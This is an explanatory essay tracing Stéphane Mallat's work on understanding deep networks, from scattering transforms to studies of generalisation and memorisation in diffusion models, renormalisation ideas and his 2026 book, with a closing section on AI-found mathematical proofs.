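In the slides of a 2016 talk, *Understanding (or not) Deep Convolutional Networks*, Mallat listed the relevant branches of mathematics and added "Little is understood." He framed the task as finding a problem's symmetries and representing the data so that a simple classifier can ignore those symmetries. His scattering transform did this for shifts and small deformations. Learned networks seemed to do it for more complicated symmetries too, while still distinguishing images that look alike but have different labels. Mallat noted that these two functions are hard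 to separate in a trained network because the same weights perform both.

### Putting some learning back

One way to separate them is to fix most of the network in advance and train only the rest. Zarka and colleagues did this in 2019 when they added a learned dictionary to scattering. The dictionary accounted for most of the gain in accuracy. Removing another learned part, which only compressed the scattering output, lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points.

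Mallat's group later built "learned scattering" networks, which filter images with fixed wavelets and learn only how to combine the outputs. These helped with a problem from his 2020 lectures, that a network's weights depend on where training starts. In *A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes* (Guth, Ménard and colleagues, 2023), Mallat and his co-authors treat each neuron's weights as a random draw and look for what stays the same from one training run to the next.

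For a single layer the argument is short. Take two pictures x and x′, multiply each neuron's responses to them, and average over all n neurons:

k(x, x′) = (1/n) Σ σ(⟨wᵢ, x⟩) σ(⟨wᵢ, x′⟩)

Here wᵢ is the list of weights of neuron i, and σ is the neuron's output rule, such as max(0, t). With enough neurons, this average approaches a value that depends only on the distribution of the weights, much as the average of many dice rolls settles near 3.5. Two wide layers with different weights from the same distribution will therefore give nearly the same similarity between any two pictures. Their outputs differ by little more than a rotation, which changes the coordinates but not the distances.

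The next layer has to undo that rotation. Guth and colleagues observed that the weights of trained networks rotate to match. Assuming this, they proved that a whole deep network converges to a single deterministic function as its layers widen.

They then tested a stricter version on learned scattering networks trained on CIFAR-10. They kept only the covariances of the weights, which describe how the weights vary together, and drew new weights at random. When the networks were wide enough, those with new weights classified pictures about as well as the originals. The covariances also involved relatively few directions, which they could approximate from each layer's inputs without labels.

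This is an advance on 2020 because it identifies something a network has learned that does not depend on where training started. But Guth and colleagues consider the stricter version too restrictive to describe all trained networks, and they do not model the training process. Their theorem also does not explain why the learned function gives right answers on new pictures.

### From naming pictures to generating them

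In his 2022 course at the Collège de France, Mallat presented learning, with or without labels, as estimating a probability distribution. For photographs, this distribution gives realistic pictures a much higher probability than random dots. The architecture supplies prior information about the distribution. He taught that probabilistic models often describe data with many variables in finer detail than deterministic models do.

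Estimating the distribution is harder than naming the animal in a picture, because the model has to account for every pixel. It also makes some failures easy to see, because a researcher can generate pictures from the model and look at them. Mallat already had some interest in this by 2016, when his slides included textures generated from scattering measurements, as well as faces and bedrooms that other researchers had generated with deep networks.

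The new approach did not make him more confident about the theory. In the abstract of *Mathematical mysteries of deep neural networks*, a talk recorded in July 2022, Mallat said that "we mostly do not understand the underlying mathematics" by which networks avoid the curse of dimensionality (Mallat, 2025).

The best-known generators of pictures are diffusion models, which turn noise into an image by repeated denoising with a trained network. To train one, researchers add random noise of size σ to a picture x, giving y, and have the network estimate x from y. The estimate with the smallest average squared error is E[x | y], the average of all the pictures that could have produced y, weighted by their probability. An old formula connects this estimate with p_σ, the distribution of noisy pictures:

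∇ log p_σ(y) = (E[x | y] − y) / σ²

Moving from the noisy picture towards the best estimate of the clean picture increases its probability fastest. The generator starts from pure noise and takes many such small steps. If the denoiser were perfect at every noise level, the generator would produce each picture with the right probability.

A network can also do well on its training pictures by memorising them. Researchers had already found that Stable Diffusion and other generators could reproduce some of the pictures they were trained on, which raised the question of whether diffusion models learn the distribution at all.

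### Two networks, separate faces

Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, tested this with an experiment that Mallat helped to design and write up. They took a collection of celebrity photographs, reduced them to 80 by 80 pixels, and removed duplicates. They then trained two networks of the same architecture on separate sets of these faces, with no picture in common, and had both generate a face from the same starting noise. They repeated this with sets of different sizes:

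| Pictures in each training set | What the two networks generated |
|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Near-copies of their own training pictures |
| 1,000 | Faces similar to a training picture, distorted in places |
| 100,000 | Nearly the same face as each other, unlike any in their training sets |

Networks trained on 100,000 pictures learned nearly the same thing regardless of which photographs they had seen. They also denoised new faces as accurately as training faces at every noise level. A grid with a spacing of 0.1 would need at least 10^6,400 examples for pictures of this size, so 100,000 is tiny by comparison. Kadkhodaie and colleagues also ran the test on photographs of bedrooms and with a second, smaller architecture.

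The agreement is stronger evidence of generalisation than a good test score, but it doesn't show that the networks learned the correct distribution. The networks shared an architecture and a training method, so they could make the same errors. Kadkhodaie and colleagues acknowledge this. They take the quality of the generated faces as a sign, but not a guarantee, that the errors are small.

The copying may have stopped partly because the networks lacked space. The main network had 7.6 million parameters, while a hundred pictures contain 640,000 pixels and a hundred thousand contain 640 million, far too many to store exactly. This does not explain why two networks that could not memorise their pictures should produce the same new face.

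### Waves that follow the edges

Kadkhodaie and colleagues looked for the answer in how the networks remove noise. They built their networks without additive constants, which lets them write the denoised picture as

f(y) = Σ λₖ ⟨y, eₖ⟩ eₖ

The network in effect splits the noisy picture into patterns eₖ, keeps those with λₖ near 1, and suppresses those with λₖ near 0. Older wavelet denoisers do this too, but they use the same patterns for every picture, whereas here both the patterns and the factors λₖ depend on y. For a face, the patterns were waves running along the contours and across the smooth areas, which the researchers call "geometry-adaptive harmonic bases". A few of these waves describe most of a face, so the representation is sparse, with a dictionary that adjusts to the picture.

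They tested the idea on artificial pictures for which they knew something about the best possible denoiser. Mathematicians had already shown that waves of this kind are close to optimal for pictures made of smooth regions separated by smooth edges. On these pictures, the network's error fell at nearly the best possible rate as the noise decreased.

The failures are more informative. One set of images showed a disk with five variables: its two position coordinates, its size, its brightness, and the brightness of the background. An ideal denoiser therefore needs only five patterns when there is little noise. The network found close matches to all five but also kept unnecessary waves along the disk's edge and in the background, which let noise through. In another test, the researchers rearranged the pixels of every face image in the same way. This destroys no information, so an ideal denoiser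 would do just as well as before, but the network did much worse.

Networks of this kind therefore seem biased towards waves that follow edges, even when something else would work better. They do well on photographs because photographs suit this bias. Since 2016 Mallat had been asking for a regularity in the data and evidence that networks use it, and this finding comes close to that. It is not a theorem, however. Kadkhodaie and colleagues do not define the class of waves mathematically, and they only suggest that the convolutions produce the oscillations while the max(0, t) rule makes them follow the edges.

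### Stopping before the copying starts

A later study, *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues, 2025), suggests that the length of training also matters. The researchers trained networks with about four million parameters on 32-by-32-pixel pictures of faces and checked for copies as training went on. They counted a generated face as a copy if its nearest training picture was less than a third as far away as the second nearest.

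The networks produced good faces after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the size of the training set. They began copying their training pictures after about 300 steps per picture, which is 300,000 steps with 1,000 pictures and three million with 10,000. A network generates good new faces between those two points, even if it has enough parameters to memorise its training set later.

Copying still started later with larger training sets when Bonnaire and colleagues used every picture at every step, which ruled out the explanation that the network copies later because it sees each picture less often. They think the delay occurs because networks learn smooth functions first, and fitting the training pictures exactly requires a very jagged one. They also calculated both times in a simplified model and found the same pattern.

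Kadkhodaie and colleagues had credited the preferences built into both the architecture and the training method, so the two papers are compatible. But the architecture alone cannot explain why the same network can generate new faces at one stage of training and copies at another. According to Bonnaire and colleagues, the architecture prevents copying indefinitely only when there are more training pictures than the network can fit exactly.

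Mallat's own follow-up went back to scattering. *Beyond sparse denoising in frames* (Cuvelle-Magar and Mallat, 2025) asks whether fixed wavelets can denoise pictures made of smooth regions and smooth edges as well as a deep network does. As the noise level σ falls, the squared error of a standard wavelet method shrinks roughly in proportion to σ, however smooth the edges. The best possible error shrinks like σ^(2α/(α+1)), where α measures how smooth the regions and edges are. With α = 2, cutting the noise to a tenth divides the wavelet error by about 10 and the best possible error by about 21.

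Cuvelle-Magar and Mallat's denoiser searches for an image close to the noisy one that makes some scattering measurements small in total and others large. Earlier sparse methods only made quantities small. Cuvelle-Magar and Mallat proved that the small measurements reflect the smoothness of the edges, and that the large ones reflect the way strong wavelet responses gather along curves. In their experiments, the denoiser reached the best possible rate for values of α up to 2 without learning any filters. They conjecture that it always does, but have not proved it. They write of deep denoisers that "their mathematical properties are not understood".

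### Pixels as particles

Physics has become more prominent in Mallat's explanations. In the 2024 interview with Foffano, he suggested thinking of each pixel as a particle. Recognising a dog then means working out how a great many particles interact to form larger structures, which is the kind of problem statistical physicists study.

One of their methods is the renormalisation group, which describes a system scale by scale. A physicist replaces each small block of particles with its average, works out how the averages interact, and repeats the process on the averages. With 2-by-2 blocks, ten rounds reduce a picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels to about one number. Mallat sees the same gradual grouping in the architecture of neural networks.

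He had just given lectures on "inverse renormalisation", which runs this process backwards. Let x₀ be the full picture and x₁, x₂, …, x_J its coarser and coarser versions. Then

p(x₀) = p(x_J) p(x_{J−1} | x_J) … p(x₀ | x₁)

A model can therefore start from the coarsest version and learn to add detail, represented by wavelets, at each scale. The equation holds for any distribution, so it doesn't make the problem easier by itself. It helps if each new detail depends mainly on its surroundings, given the coarser picture. For instance, to sharpen an eye in a blurred face, you probably don't need to look closely at the ear. This is the separation of scales from Mallat's earlier courses, now applied to probabilities.

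Mallat also hopes that physicists will benefit. He said they had used these tools only on relatively simple problems, and named turbulence and the clustering of matter in the universe as harder cases with long-range interactions. He said he and his collaborators were "trying to show" this, so it was still a research programme. He did not repeat in the interview that networks are a mystery, but nobody asked him about it.

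### The 2025 profile and the 2026 book

The September 2025 CNRS News profile presents the same idea without the physics. A network first separates the coarse outline of a face, then represents the eyes relative to the face and the pupils relative to the eyes. A wavelet transform is the first step in building this hierarchy. In deeper layers, some neurons respond only to very specific things, such as a melody or a face. Mallat compares these layers to rich, specialised "mathematical dictionaries" whose properties scientists still understand poorly.

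Part of this account dates back to at least 2016, when one of his slides about AlexNet carried the label "Wavelets". In public, he has drawn nearly the same line for nine years between the early layers he can explain and the deep ones he can't, although his group has learned a good deal about particular networks in that time.

His book came out on 10 September 2026. He had used its phrase "not so artificial" that March for a public discussion with the computer scientist Taraneh Sayadi, according to Collège de France's *Not-so-artificial intelligences*. CNRS Editions describes AI as probably a break in how people do things, but says its progress brings out a continuity of ideas. According to a review on the French site Littéramath, the book covers early symbolic AI, the coding of information, wavelets, his start-up and neural networks, and closes with a plea for teaching. The emphasis on continuity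 fits the way sparsity and separation of scales recur in his career, but neither description is evidence that he now considers the deep layers explained.

### Language models and machine-made proofs

Mallat has said much less about language models than about images. In the 2022 abstract and the 2024 interview, he includes language among the successes of deep learning, but he does not give an account of how a network learns it comparable to his account of faces. The reviewer, not Mallat, chose to open the Littéramath review with large language models.

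If Mallat has commented publicly on the theorems that AI systems proved in 2026, his comments have not been widely reported. His former co-author Gabriel Peyré discussed them in *Le Jour où… « L'IA a fait des maths mieux que moi »*, written in November for the CNRS magazine (Peyré, 2026). He describes an OpenAI proof about the equations of fluid motion, the company's release of more than 700 mathematical manuscripts, and Anthropic's proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Peyré accepts that AI can now find proofs that he would have missed.

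Peyré sees less effect so far on applied mathematics, the field he shares with Mallat. He found only one result in the OpenAI manuscripts related to his own research. When he works with biologists on how cells develop, the difficulty is often finding a mathematical question whose answer would reveal something about the cells, and he would find it very hard to hand that step to AI.

Mallat's research includes a conjecture about the scattering denoiser that is precise enough for an AI system to attempt a proof now. It also covers the waves that deep denoisers learn, but someone first has to define them well enough to state a theorem.
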